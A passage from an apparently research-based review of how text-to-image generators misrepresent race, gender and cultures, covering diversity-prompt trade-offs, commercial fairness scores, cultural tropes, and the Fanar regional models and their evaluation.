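In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error in DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, because Google had already paused Gemini's image generation of people. They compiled 756 cases, each a group of people in a historical event, such as the delegates at a signing. They asked both models for pictures of each group, with and without an added instruction such as "from diverse racial groups", and used a classifier to label the faces.

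One of their measures is the share of all possible groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone at an event was White and the picture shows White and Black people, it is correct for six of the classifier's seven racial groups and scores 86%. For race, DALL-E 3's average score fell from 64.9% to about 56.5% with either of two diversity instructions. Stable Diffusion's fell from 63.7% to 60.8% with one and 58.6% with the other.

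The paper's main figure is an average fall of 11.03% in accuracy. This appears to be a relative change, since the falls in the table are all smaller than nine percentage points. In the gender results, one row is identical for both generators on all four measures, probably because of a copying error, so the race results are safer to use. Accuracy was also poor without any instruction, so the diversity instructions worsened an existing problem.

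Wan and colleagues then had a language model look up the event on Wikipedia and add the facts to the prompt. With the diversity instruction still in place, DALL-E 3's score for race rose to about 69%, higher than with no instruction. This suggests a system can vary the people it depicts when prompts are open-ended and still depict historical events accurately. The test favoured this method, though, because the researchers had used the same kind of Wikipedia search to create the correct answers.

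### Should developers intervene?

The main argument for intervening is that a generator has to draw someone, and its default is already skewed, so leaving the model alone would keep that skew. Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* that AI-generated portraits of people in science and technology jobs showed almost only White men, most of them older. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), most participants in a community evaluation considered Western defaults a problem. Some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default but objected to it always being Western, and participants suggested showing pictures from a range of cultures.

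The objection is that a general instruction to vary people can override both the facts and the user's request, often without the user seeing it. The developer also has to choose which mix of people to aim for. The Gemini case and the historical tests support the concern about overriding facts and requests. They are evidence against applying one rule to every prompt, but little evidence against varying the people in pictures of dog walkers. The objection to hidden choices applies even to those pictures, but showing users the rewritten prompt or letting them choose the target mix would largely answer it.

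### How much do commercial products differ?

The July 2025 comparison of 13 commercial generators by Contreras also shows how far products can differ on gender. Because an overall share of men can hide opposite skews in different jobs, as it did for Runway's Gen-4, Contreras calculated a fairness score:

fairness = 1 − (2/3) · (|p_m − 0.5| + |p_f − 0.5| + |p_n − 0.5|)

The three values are the shares of men in male-dominated jobs (p_m), female-dominated jobs (p_f) and jobs without a strong stereotype (p_n). An even split in all three gives a score of 1. The table shows five of the models.

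| Model | Men in male-dominated jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs | Men in other jobs | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 37.5% | 44% | 0.78 |
| Amazon Titan v2 | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Google Imagen 4 Fast | 88% | 24% | 60% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 96% | 16% | 88% | 0.21 |
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 24% | 96% | 0.19 |

Nova Canvas was the only model without a statistically significant difference between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, but its gap was still 26.5 points. The samples were small and the test corrected for many comparisons, which made significance harder to reach.

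Contreras concludes that strong bias results from design choices and is not inevitable. The claim that it isn't inevitable is well supported, since Amazon's commercial model, Nova Canvas, came fairly close to an even split. It is plausible that design choices cause the bias, but the study can't show which choices mattered. Contreras thinks prompt rewriting or output filtering most likely explains Nova Canvas's result, but had no access to Amazon's training data, tuning or rewritten prompts. The test also didn't measure whether balancing the output caused other problems, such as errors in historical pictures.

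A good result on gender also doesn't guarantee one on race. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell with prompts that hinted at race through a place, an occupation or a surname, using 50 variants of each. It compared the apparent race of the people in the pictures with public demographic data. Imagen 4 Fast had the third-best fairness score for gender in Contreras's test, but it over-represented White people more than the other two models did, and its skin tones were lighter and less varied.

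## How do image generators misrepresent cultures?

An image generator can draw people of every skin tone and still get their cultures wrong. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) asked 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh to judge generated pictures of those cultures. The researchers turned subjects the participants suggested into 120 prompts for DALL-E, Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion.

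The participants described three kinds of failure: generators sometimes did not recognise a cultural subject, showed a dominant culture when the prompt named another or none, or repeated tropes, the stock images outsiders have of a place. Each participant saw only four pictures for each of four or five prompts, so the study shows what kinds of error occur but not how often. The researchers also did not systematically vary the wording of the prompts, which they say limits what they can conclude about causes.

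### Subjects the generator does not recognise

Heer Ranjha is a folk tale about two lovers from rural Punjab. When given the title as a prompt, DALL-E left out Heer, the woman, and drew a man who looked like a North Indian king, although Ranjha comes from a farming family. The generators imitated Monet and Picasso well but failed to imitate South Asian painters such as Sadequain and Tagore.

One likely reason is that a generator draws something for every prompt, even one containing a name that was rare in its training data. If few training captions mention Heer Ranjha, the prompt's vectors may carry little more than a vague association with South Asia and the past, and the generator fills in the rest with whatever often accompanied that association in training. Pouget and colleagues found experimental support for the role of the data. Models they trained on captions from all over the world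 recognised landmarks better than models trained only on English captions, although these models identify pictures and do not generate them.

*The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida et al., 2024) tested whether image generators depict dishes correctly. Volunteers submitted the names of 765 dishes. The researchers chose 30 from each of five African countries, plus a set of American dishes for comparison, and generated pictures of them with three models. People from each country then judged whether the pictures showed the right dish.

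| Country | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5.1% | 28.8% | 9.5% |
| Cameroon | 19.0% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Kenya | 22.8% | 39.3% | 16.2% |
| Nigeria | 18.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| South Africa | 31.9% | 54.1% | 16.4% |
| United States | 76.9% | 83.2% | 41.6% |

Convincing pictures of food often showed the wrong dish. For Cameroon, 94.7% of DALL-E 3's pictures contained food and the reviewers rated nearly all of them as clear, but only 14.6% showed the right dish. When a generator could not reproduce an African dish, it tended to draw a generic soup or stew with assorted vegetables.

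All three models are now old, and some dishes had only one reviewer. Part of the gap may also come from the dishes' names, since an English name such as "apple pie" describes the dish, while "adalu" helps only if the word was in the model's training data.

More than half of the 765 dishes were missing from WorldCuisines, a food dataset built from Wikipedia. It has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which it assigns to many countries. Contributors listed three distinct pottages from Nigeria alone. Magomere and colleagues infer that the generators' training data has similar gaps, but they did not test this by searching that data or retraining a model.

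Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tested five generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image-1 and Flux.1 Dev. They worked with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, and with blind and partially sighted people in Britain, whose canes and braille devices they treated as part of a shared culture. Each group helped list the essential features of two objects. The researchers then generated 50 pictures of each object and counted those that had every listed feature.

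| Object | Community | Acceptable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | Blind people in Britain | 40% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | Tamil Nadu | 18% |
| Kasavu saree | Kerala | 12% |
| Mridangam (drum) | Tamil Nadu | 10% |
| Braille notetaker | Blind people in Britain | 8% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | Kerala | 0% |

A picture failed if it lacked a single feature, so the rates partly reflect a strict standard. But when generators made errors, they often substituted a more familiar object. Workshop participants saw canes that looked like walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use, and pallanguzhi boards that looked like checkers. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study in which people in the Global South looked for harmful output, also found that generators often replaced a regional concept with its nearest Western equivalent. The most frequent failure it recorded was rendering culturally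 significant objects incorrectly.

A subject can also be missing because a safety filter blocks it. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) had to leave out South Sudan because OpenAI's interface flagged every prompt that named it. He could not get pictures for Sudan or Myanmar either. Urman and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 refused political prompts more often when the prompts concerned non-Western or authoritarian places.

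### Whose culture appears by default

When Qadri and colleagues used the prompt "A photo of a house of worship", they got American-looking churches. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured such defaults in five open models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large. They generated images of houses, meals, weddings and other subjects for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and repeated the prompts without naming a country.

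They grouped the pictures into clusters by their CLIP vectors and compared how two countries' pictures were spread over the clusters:

h = 2 · c · (1 − J) / (c + 1 − J)

Here c is the cosine similarity between the two countries' lists of cluster shares, and J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the lists are identical and grows as they differ. If c is 0.95 and J is 0.15, h is about 0.90. An h of 1 means the two countries' pictures are divided among the clusters in the same proportions.

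Pictures with no country specified were most similar to the American ones, with a score of 0.892. China and Korea scored 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria 0.864, so this measure shows only a slight American default. A second test gives stronger evidence, because in all five models both the American pictures and those with no country specified looked more like the "modern" pictures than the "traditional" ones. Pictures of the other countries mostly showed no clear lean either way, so these models did not generally place the rest of the world in the past.

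The captions may explain this. The United States is over-represented in them, and Americans often leave out the country's name, so the plain word "kitchen" probably accompanies American kitchens more than any others. A generator that faithfully copied its captions would then default to American pictures. None of these studies tested this explanation by changing the captions and retraining a generator, but Urman and colleagues' experiment with two open generators is consistent with it. Without a prompt rewriter, naming the United States in the prompt added nothing distinctively American to the pictures.

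Image generators default to Western imagery in some cases and to a neighbouring culture's in others. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants in Qadri and colleagues' study complained that India stood in for all of South Asia. The prompt "South Asian family" produced clothes they considered Indian. A prompt about Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours the struggle for the Bengali language, produced Hindi text. In *Back to the Communities*, evaluators from Kazakhstan found Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Russian elements in pictures of their country, and some people in pictures of Switzerland wore Bavarian lederhosen.

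### Majorities and minorities within a country

Participants in Qadri and colleagues' study saw a similar hierarchy within India. The generators drew famous North Indian monuments such as the Red Fort fairly well, but not Rajwadi Holi, a regional version of the spring festival. The prompt "Indian cultural dancers" mostly produced dances associated with the upper castes. A participant who is Dalit, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, said that the prompt "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house" produced an upper-caste celebration.

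Dominant groups are overrepresented in web data because more of their events reach the web and more of those events have English captions. Captions also tend to name the country rather than the group. The words "Indian wedding" therefore accompany whichever weddings people publish most, and a generator that favours the most typical picture will draw those. The dominant group in this data is the one whose lives appear most often in published and captioned photographs, and it need not be the largest. Upper-caste Indians, for example, are a minority of India's population.

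Naming a minority group in the prompt may not make the images much more representative. Outsiders such as journalists and charities take many of the captioned photographs of marginalised groups, often to illustrate a problem. For the prompt "Daily life of a Dalit person", image generators produced scenes of dirt and hardship, with none of the songs and dances that a Dalit study participant considered part of that life. A group can therefore be missing from generated images of its country and appear as a stereotype when a user asks for it.

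This explanation fits the examples, but the studies did not test it. The comparison also rests on participants' impressions. Johnson and colleagues reported low results for Kerala and Tamil Nadu but did not test a national Indian symbol for comparison. The most extreme case is in *Back to the Communities*, where a participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform without getting a recognisable picture of Rohingya culture.

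### Dressed for the wrong occasion

Tropes are a problem even when the generator recognises the subject. For the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", it produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws. A Pakistani participant said the image lacked the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork.

Alsudais measured how often image generators use one trope, traditional clothing. DALL-E 3 and Google's Nano Banana Pro each generated pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working at a laptop, for a total of 2,060 pictures. People wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of them. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia, compared with an average of about 22% for the rest of the world. It was also above average for low-income countries, at 53.3%. Among the activities, cooking had the highest share (44.7%)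 and laptop work the lowest (12.1%).

These figures are not error rates, because Alsudais had no data on what people wear in each country, and traditional dress is everyday clothing in some of them. The figures also include football pictures in which only a spectator wore traditional dress. Clothes that no one would wear for sport are better evidence of a trope. They appeared in 13.6% of DALL-E 3's jogging and football pictures and in 18.2% of Nano Banana Pro's, so the newer model did no better. Countries in the Middle East and North Africa were again among the most affected.

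Image generators also stereotype rich countries. Urman and colleagues found that prompt rewriters added the narrowest vocabulary to prompts about Switzerland and the Nordic countries. They added snow, pines and birches to prompts about Finland, even when the prompts were about advertising, politics or family life.

Activities rooted in a particular culture seem hardest for generators. *Culture in Action* (2025) reports that they did best on activities found everywhere, such as eating and concerts, and worst on celebrations. The evidence for newer models is less direct, because Park and colleagues tested GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 for social stereotypes, not cultural accuracy. They found that Korean prompts generally produced more stereotypes than English ones, with a difference of 17.4 percentage points for Nano Banana 2's photos. This suggests that a test in English can understate stereotyping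 for people who use other languages.

### How a trope gets into the picture

Captions may be one source of the misrepresentation. A family in Lahore has little reason to caption a photograph of its dinner "Pakistani dinner", but a travel site does. The country's name would therefore appear mostly on pictures of what visitors find remarkable. An Indian participant in Qadri and colleagues' study said the generated pictures felt like "tourist's photos". Seshadri and colleagues showed that a similar mismatch between captions and prompts affects the gender of engineers in generated pictures, but its effect on pictures of national cultures remains untested.

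Guidance could then exaggerate the pattern, because it favours features that set pictures for the prompt apart from pictures in general. Suppose traditional dress appears in 20% of the unguided pictures for a country and in 2% of pictures overall. The odds are 0.25 for the country and about 0.02 overall, a ratio of 12.25. With the idealised formula for guidance and w = 1,

odds with guidance = 0.25 × 12.25 ≈ 3.06

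or about 75% of the pictures. A feature that most people in the country lack becomes the usual one because it is distinctive. The experiments on guidance measured gender, race and coloured digits, so this too is only a plausible route for culture.

Prompt rewriting is the best-tested explanation for how image generators misrepresent cultures. Alsudais found the word "traditional" in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for DALL-E 3 pictures that showed traditional clothes, and in 16.6% of those for other pictures. This is only a correlation, and cooking prompts account for part of it. The rewriter added the word to 88% of them, where it could describe the food instead of the clothes. Urman and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing pictures made from original and rewritten prompts. Their main test used only English prompts, but in a follow-up on Switzerland, rewriting had an effect beyond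 that of the prompt's language.

Prompt rewriting is only one source of bias. In the three commercial systems that Urman and colleagues audited, on average 33% to 46% of the terms that distinguished a place's pictures were already distinctive in its rewritten prompts. The rest appeared only in the pictures.

Automatic scores may also favour tropes. Alsudais used CLIP, GPT-4.1 mini and ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, to rate how well each picture fitted its prompt. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothes, although no prompt had asked for such clothes. When Alsudais removed the country from the prompt, the preference disappeared for ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini. A developer who used such scores to filter training data or choose the best of several pictures would therefore tend to select traditional dress, but Alsudais did not test this.

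### Correct objects in misleading pictures

In the generated pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore a shalwar kameez, a long shirt over loose trousers, and most also wore prayer caps. The shalwar kameez is common there, but a participant pointed out that Western clothes are also quite common among Pakistani men. The set as a whole leaves out men who dress differently. Checking one picture at a time would miss this error, because any one of them could pass for a real photograph.

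Image generators can also put real elements of a culture in the wrong setting. *Back to the Communities* reports that Google's Gemini added shamrocks, flags and leprechaun hats, which suit St Patrick's Day, to a birthday party in Ireland. Mexican evaluators saw colourful Day of the Dead decorations in scenes of ordinary life and suspected the influence of the Pixar film *Coco*. Pictures generated for Kampala, Uganda's capital, showed rural scenes with thatched huts, which exist in Uganda but poorly represent the city.

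In other pictures, the main object is right but some details are wrong. Most of the generators in Johnson and colleagues' test left out the black disc on the head of the mridangam, which is essential to its sound. GPT Image-1's drums failed mainly because it covered their bodies with patterns that mridangams do not have. Magomere and colleagues' reviewers noticed that generators often showed African dishes in rough clay bowls with a generic "African" pattern, regardless of what people in the dish's country would use. Someone who doesn't know the culture may take such decoration as a sign of authenticity.

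### Culture as surface decoration

Users who notice such errors can ask an editing model to fix them. Seo and colleagues tested this by asking each of five open editing models, five times in a row, to change a picture so that it represented, for example, a traditional house in Kenya. Seventeen people rated pictures of their own countries from 1 to 5 for image quality and for cultural representation, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

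After five edits, the human score had fallen by an average of 44.2%, though the paper's separate results for each model and country give an average fall of about 41%. CLIPScore, a standard measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, rose by 0.7%. A flag or a familiar set of colours may be enough to keep a picture matching the word "Kenya" even as the building gets worse.

At least one standard measure, an automatic aesthetic score, also fell. The human score mixes cultural accuracy with image quality, and it fell about as far for the United States as for Nigeria, so much of the loss may be ordinary damage from repeated editing. Stable Diffusion 3.5 lost only 3% on average, but it also changed the pictures least.

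The clearest evidence of decoration comes from another test, in which two models had to transform a scene into the style of another country. They kept the layout and often signalled the new country with symbols or a change of colours, while clothes, buildings and signs stayed the same or got worse. People often kept their original appearance when the target was an African or Asian country. The pictures also tended to turn into drawings or paintings, except those for the United States, which stayed photographic. The researchers judged these results by eye, and the word "style" in the prompt may have encouraged superficial changes.

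### What participants could not reduce to a checklist

For *Back to the Communities*, researchers at British universities set out to build a benchmark from a list of cultural elements such as food, clothing and festivals. They showed the list to 34 people in three workshops. Participants added elements such as posture, hairstyles and tribal marks, but those with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test. Others found the generated pictures "kind of off" but couldn't explain why. The researchers abandoned the benchmark and instead had small groups discuss pictures of their own cultures.

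In one study, researchers generated 312 pictures with Gemini for eight countries. Members of the research team and 16 other people from the same cultures rated them. The raters found nearly 75% of the pictures stereotypical, and about half of those also demeaning. Their satisfaction with the pictures was only weakly related to whether they had found such faults.

The groups also differed in whether they found stereotypes demeaning. The Swiss group considered every picture of Switzerland stereotypical but none demeaning, because the country promotes that image of itself to tourists. The Ugandan group considered 60% of its pictures demeaning, and one member feared that they would keep tourists away.

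Members of the same group also disagreed. The only German-speaking Swiss evaluator noticed the Bavarian clothes, which the French speakers missed. Irish people living abroad objected more to the constant pints of Guinness than those in Ireland did, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced. The groups were too small to represent their countries, but a yes-or-no answer to "Is this demeaning?" would have hidden these differences.

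Checklists work better for single objects. Judgements based on Johnson and colleagues' checklists matched those of most participants on over 80% of the workshop pictures, although the participants' judgements had also shaped the checklists. Participants still disagreed with one another on a third of the pictures, and the researchers left out highly contested features, such as red tape on a guide cane.

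## Does training a model for one region give an accurate picture of it?

One response to these failures is to train an image generator on pictures from the region that will use it. Fanar, a family of Arabic AI models from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, is a well-documented attempt. Regional training can teach a model to draw landmarks, dishes and clothes that it drew badly before, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will show the region's real variety, which the published tests mostly don't measure.

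### Missing knowledge and unwanted defaults

*Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first image generator, built by fine-tuning the open model Stable Cascade. The paper distinguishes a knowledge problem, which arises when a model has seen too few pictures of a subject, from a preference problem, which concerns what the model draws when the prompt leaves a choice open. As an example of the knowledge problem, Stable Cascade drew "American children playing basketball" in more detail than "Qatari children playing basketball".

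Abbas and colleagues argue that more web data would not fix the lack of knowledge, because pictures from the Middle East would remain a tiny share and a model's limited capacity goes to subjects in proportion to how often they appear. They therefore used Wikipedia articles in several languages to build a four-level tree of more than 5,000 visual concepts. One branch runs from food and drink through beverages and Pakistan to falooda, a sweet cold drink. They searched for these concepts and found about 200,000 captioned pictures, about half of which passed the quality filters. They then trained separate models on different categories of pictures, had users rate hundreds of the results, and averaged the weights of the best models.

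To create preference data, the team wrote rules of the form "A should B" or "A should not B", such as "Muslims should not drink alcohol". They wrote three prompts for each rule: a neutral one that mentioned only the people, a positive one that showed them following the rule, and a negative one that showed them breaking it. The generator produced a picture for each prompt. The team then trained the generator to favour the rule-following picture when given the neutral prompt. They used direct preference optimisation, which tunes a generator on pairs of pictures without a separate reward model.

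These rules describe how people ought to behave, which can differ from how they do behave. Some Muslims drink alcohol, so a generator that never shows them drinking follows the norm but misrepresents the population. A Qatari service may have good reasons to follow the norm, but doing so doesn't make its pictures accurate. This step also can't supply knowledge the generator lacks, because the same generator makes both pictures in each pair.

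### How Fanar 2.0 learned the region

The second image generator started from FLUX.1-schnell, an open model from the company Black Forest Labs. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar 2.0*, report that they compiled more than 23,000 search terms, some based on prompts from Fanar's users, and ran them on Google Images and Flickr. They limited the number of pictures per term so that popular subjects would not crowd out rare ones. The searches returned over two million pictures, and filtering left about 480,000 image–text pairs. (The report puts the share that survived at 37%, but 480,000 is less than a quarter of two million, so it must have left out a step or got a number wrong.)

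Several details of this process could favour a traditional image of the region, although the team did not test for that. The search themes include traditional clothing, ceremonies and religious settings as well as daily life. A multimodal model also described each picture under headings that included "eastern", "western" and "islamic". In a photograph from the Tour of Qatar cycling race, it listed a man's thobe (a long robe) and ghutra (a headscarf) as Eastern, but professional cycling as Western. The team used such descriptions to filter the data and plan improvements. It also removed pictures with visible logos, which are probably more common on sportswear and shopping streets than on robes.

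The team made every picture square by having FLUX fill in the missing edges, so the model they meant to correct generated part of its own training data. Fine-tuning changed only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the network that removes noise. It did not change the text encoder or any associations the encoder had.

Fanar translates Arabic prompts into English because the training data has far more English captions than Arabic ones. The result depends on whether the translation preserves words such as "dallah", a type of coffee pot. A rewriting step adds detail and, in the team's words, "enforces culturally aligned constraints". The report doesn't include examples of rewritten prompts, so it is hard to know how strong these constraints are.

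Commercial rewriters can add cultural details that the prompt didn't request. When Alsudais tested a prompt for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, OpenAI's rewriter added traditional attire, a traditional dish and geometric patterns in the kitchen. Urman and colleagues showed that such additions change the pictures. A regional rewriter may describe the culture more accurately, but if it adds the same details to every prompt, the pictures will still be too uniform.

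### What the cultural score measures

The team compared its models with three others on 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Arab and Islamic subjects, generating one picture per prompt. Google's Gemini scored every picture from 0 to 100 on 12 criteria, which the team grouped into five dimensions. The table shows four of those dimensions.

| Model | Cultural compliance | Instruction following | Accuracy | Text in pictures |
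|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 1.0 | 76.60 | 74.40 | 80.30 | 31.10 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 78.90 | 72.70 | 80.70 | 30.80 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 78.59 | 83.52 | 87.82 | 49.85 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 85.15 | 96.94 | 94.92 | 79.35 |
| Fanar 2.0 | 85.49 | 78.35 | 85.71 | 43.60 |

Fine-tuning raised cultural compliance by 6.59 points over the base model. The other scores rose too, so part of the cultural gain may come from better images overall. Fanar 1.0, a tuned version of Stable Cascade, scored lower on culture than FLUX.1-schnell did without any regional training. The choice of base model can therefore matter as much as the tuning, although there is no score for the original Stable Cascade to show how much tuning helped.

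The regional model's lead over ChatGPT is only 0.34 points. The team reports a "variance error" below 0.1, which it estimated by having Gemini score pictures repeatedly. This measures inconsistency in Gemini's scoring but not chance variation in the pictures themselves. If scores varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, each model's average would have a standard error of 15/√1000, or about 0.47, so it is safer to treat the two models as tied. A general-purpose product thus did about as well on culture as a regional model in the regional developer's own test, and it followed instructions much better.

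Cultural compliance combines correct clothing and modesty, accuracy about Islam, and general fit with Arab culture. These criteria may conflict with accuracy for some prompts. One of the team's sample prompts describes a stylish woman in sunglasses at a rooftop café in Beirut. Many women in Beirut don't cover their hair or wear loose robes, so a strict modesty standard could penalise an accurate picture.

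The report presents Fanar 2.0 as independent of outside AI providers, but the base model and the judge both come from other companies. Gemini's representation of Arab culture therefore affected which versions of the model looked best during development. Even a perfectly consistent judge would apply some standard of what Arab people should look like.

### When a thobe is accurate and when it is a stereotype

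Abbas and colleagues count it as a gain that Fanar 2.0 more reliably draws men in thobes and ghutras when prompts involve Arab settings. They did not test whether it draws these clothes too often, so the concern that it might is an inference from how the score works.

One prompt describes two Qatari men playing backgammon in a traditional majlis, a room for receiving guests. Thobes suit that scene, and a generator that drew the men in business suits would probably be showing a Western default. At football practice, the same robes would be out of place. In an office in Tunis, a Gulf thobe and ghutra would be clothing from the wrong part of the Arab world. A generator could draw the garment correctly in all three pictures, but whether each picture is accurate also depends on the scene and the country.

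In other scenes only the whole set of pictures can be wrong, as with the Pakistani protest where every man wore a shalwar kameez. Suppose half of the men in a certain Doha office wear thobes. Because the judge scores each picture separately, the average over many pictures of that office is

average score = s_other + p · (s_thobe − s_other)

where p is the share of pictures with a thobe, and s_thobe and s_other are the typical scores with and without one. If these scores are 95 and 85, a model that matches the real office (p = 0.5) averages 90, and a model that always draws a thobe averages 95. If the judge scores both kinds of picture equally, the two models tie. The more varied model comes out ahead only if the judge prefers the pictures without thobes, and then a model that never draws a thobe does better still. An average of separate scores can't reward getting the mix right.

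The judge may well favour the thobe, as the automatic scorers in Alsudais's test favoured traditional clothes. Google's Nano Banana Pro, from the same Gemini family as the judge, put traditional clothes in 19 of its 21 pictures of couples cooking in the Middle East and North Africa. This is evidence only of how the family generates pictures, but the same association could also affect how it judges them.

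Alsudais's results are compatible with the Fanar team's complaint that general models show too little of what people in the region expect, because the prompts differ. The Fanar prompt "Man drinking tea from a small glass", for example, names no place, so a general model will tend to draw a Western man. A prompt that names Saudi Arabia tends to produce the traditional image instead. Training on more images of thobes could correct the Western default when a prompt names no place, but worsen the stereotype when it names a country.

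### Tests of variety

To tell whether a model's pictures of a country are accurate or stereotyped, researchers would have to generate many pictures of each of several scenes and compare them with photographs or residents' estimates. The figures below are invented.

| Scene in Qatar | Men in thobes in photographs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majlis | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Office | 50% | 45% | 100% |
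| Football practice | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Model B could get the higher score for the majlis and the office, even though Model A has learned when people wear the thobe and Model B has only learned to associate it with Qatar. Urman and colleagues use a measure of flattening for rewritten prompts that rises when a small set of distinctive words appears across many unrelated subjects. Researchers could count garments and buildings in pictures the same way. They would also need to count people other than Qatari men. Most residents of Qatar are foreign nationals, so a set of pictures of "a street in Doha" that shows only Qataris would misrepresent the city.

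To test whether a model shows differences between countries, researchers could use the same prompts to generate pictures of Qatar, Lebanon, Morocco and Sudan, remove the labels, and ask people from each country which one each picture shows. If Moroccans often mistake the pictures of Morocco for the Gulf, the model has replaced a Western default with a Gulf one. South Asian participants in earlier research similarly complained that India was used to represent its neighbours.

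Some of the material for such tests exists. For a benchmark called Oryx-Almieyar, the Fanar team chose ten culturally representative pictures from each of 20 Arab countries. Two native speakers described each picture, and about 30 dialect experts reviewed the resulting questions, roughly 12,000 in English, standard Arabic and local dialects. *Pearl* (2025), an Arabic dataset, includes questions on 61 concepts from across the Arab countries, such as the fez and Arabic coffee. Both are meant for models that answer questions about pictures, but their photographs could also serve as a reference for generated images. Ten pictures per country are enough to show whether a model confuses Morocco with Qatar, but too few to estimate how people dress in either country.

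### Regional models that describe pictures

Fanar 2.0 also includes a vision-language model, Oryx-IVU, which the team fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. About 240,000 of the training pictures show religious practices, buildings, clothes, festivals and everyday life in 22 Arab countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash described these pictures and then turned the descriptions into 24 million questions and answers. Some questions are about things absent from the picture, so the right answer is "no". These train the model not to report things just because they are likely to appear. The image encoder stayed frozen during training, so if it doesn't already capture the difference between two regional styles of embroidery, the rest of the model has little information for learning to tell them apart.

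Before choosing a base model, the team compared eight models on CAMEL-Bench, an Arabic benchmark. One was AIN, a regional model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The table compares AIN with two general models from Alibaba.

| Model | Culture | Reading text in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AIN | 78.24 | 72.07 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 75.84 | 48.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 74.25 | 46.71 |

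AIN led by more than 23 points in reading text but by only 2.4 points on culture. In this test at least, regional training helped much more with the script than with knowledge of the region. However, the benchmark may be a poor guide to culture. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, all scored 50.19 on it. The newer Qwen model did worse than its predecessor, which made the Fanar team suspicious of the benchmark, and the team developed its own tests.

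### Adjusting the strength of a culture

If regional training can go too far, developers need a way to control how far it goes. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, tested one on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They fine-tuned a separate copy of its image network for each of 16 countries and subtracted the original weights:

τ_c = θ_c − θ_0

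Here θ_0 stands for all the weights before training and θ_c for the weights after training on country c. The difference, τ_c, is the country's cultural vector. To generate a picture, they added a chosen fraction α of it to the original model:

θ = θ_0 + α · τ_c

If training moved one weight from 0.40 to 0.60, the vector's value for that weight is 0.20. With α = 0.7, the model uses 0.54, and with α = 2 it uses 0.80. Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. Changing α requires no further training.

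The training and test prompts came from the benchmark in *Culture in Action*, which covers 576 activities, such as greetings, dances and meals. GPT-4o rated each picture from 1 to 5 on three scales. Alignment is how well the picture shows the activity as it would typically look in that country. Exaggeration is how much it overdoes cultural elements, and hallucination is how much in it is wrong or foreign. The researchers combined them into a single score:

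faithfulness = [alignment + (6 − exaggeration) + (6 − hallucination)] / 3

The table shows the averages for vectors learned from AI-generated pictures.

| Setting | Alignment | Exaggeration | Hallucination | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.44 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| α = 0.3 | 4.05 | 1.88 | 1.56 | 4.20 |
| α = 0.5 | 4.32 | 1.84 | 1.31 | 4.39 |
| α = 0.7 | 4.56 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 4.46 |
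| Full fine-tuning (α = 1) | 4.49 | 2.39 | 1.26 | 4.28 |
| α = 2 | 1.38 | 4.61 | 4.00 | 1.59 |

Up to 0.5, the vector improved every score. Between 0.5 and 0.7, alignment kept rising, but so did exaggeration. Beyond 0.7, all the scores got worse, and at 2 the pictures became incoherent. The combined score doesn't show where this trade-off starts, because it peaks at 0.7, after exaggeration has risen from its low at 0.5. A developer who worries more about stereotypes than about missing details would choose 0.5.

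The best setting may differ for other data. On a second dataset, about families, religion and important dates, exaggeration hardly changed between α = 0.3 and 0.7, and alignment at α = 2 was still higher than in the original model. Another option is to train only part of the network. When the researchers trained a single block in the later half, alignment reached 4.39 with exaggeration of 1.88, close to the result for the whole network at α = 0.5.

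Fanar's adapters are also a learned difference from the original weights, so its developers could scale them in the same way. They could then plot the cultural score and the variety of clothes at several strengths to see whether the score keeps rising after the variety starts to fall.

### Activities the model had not seen

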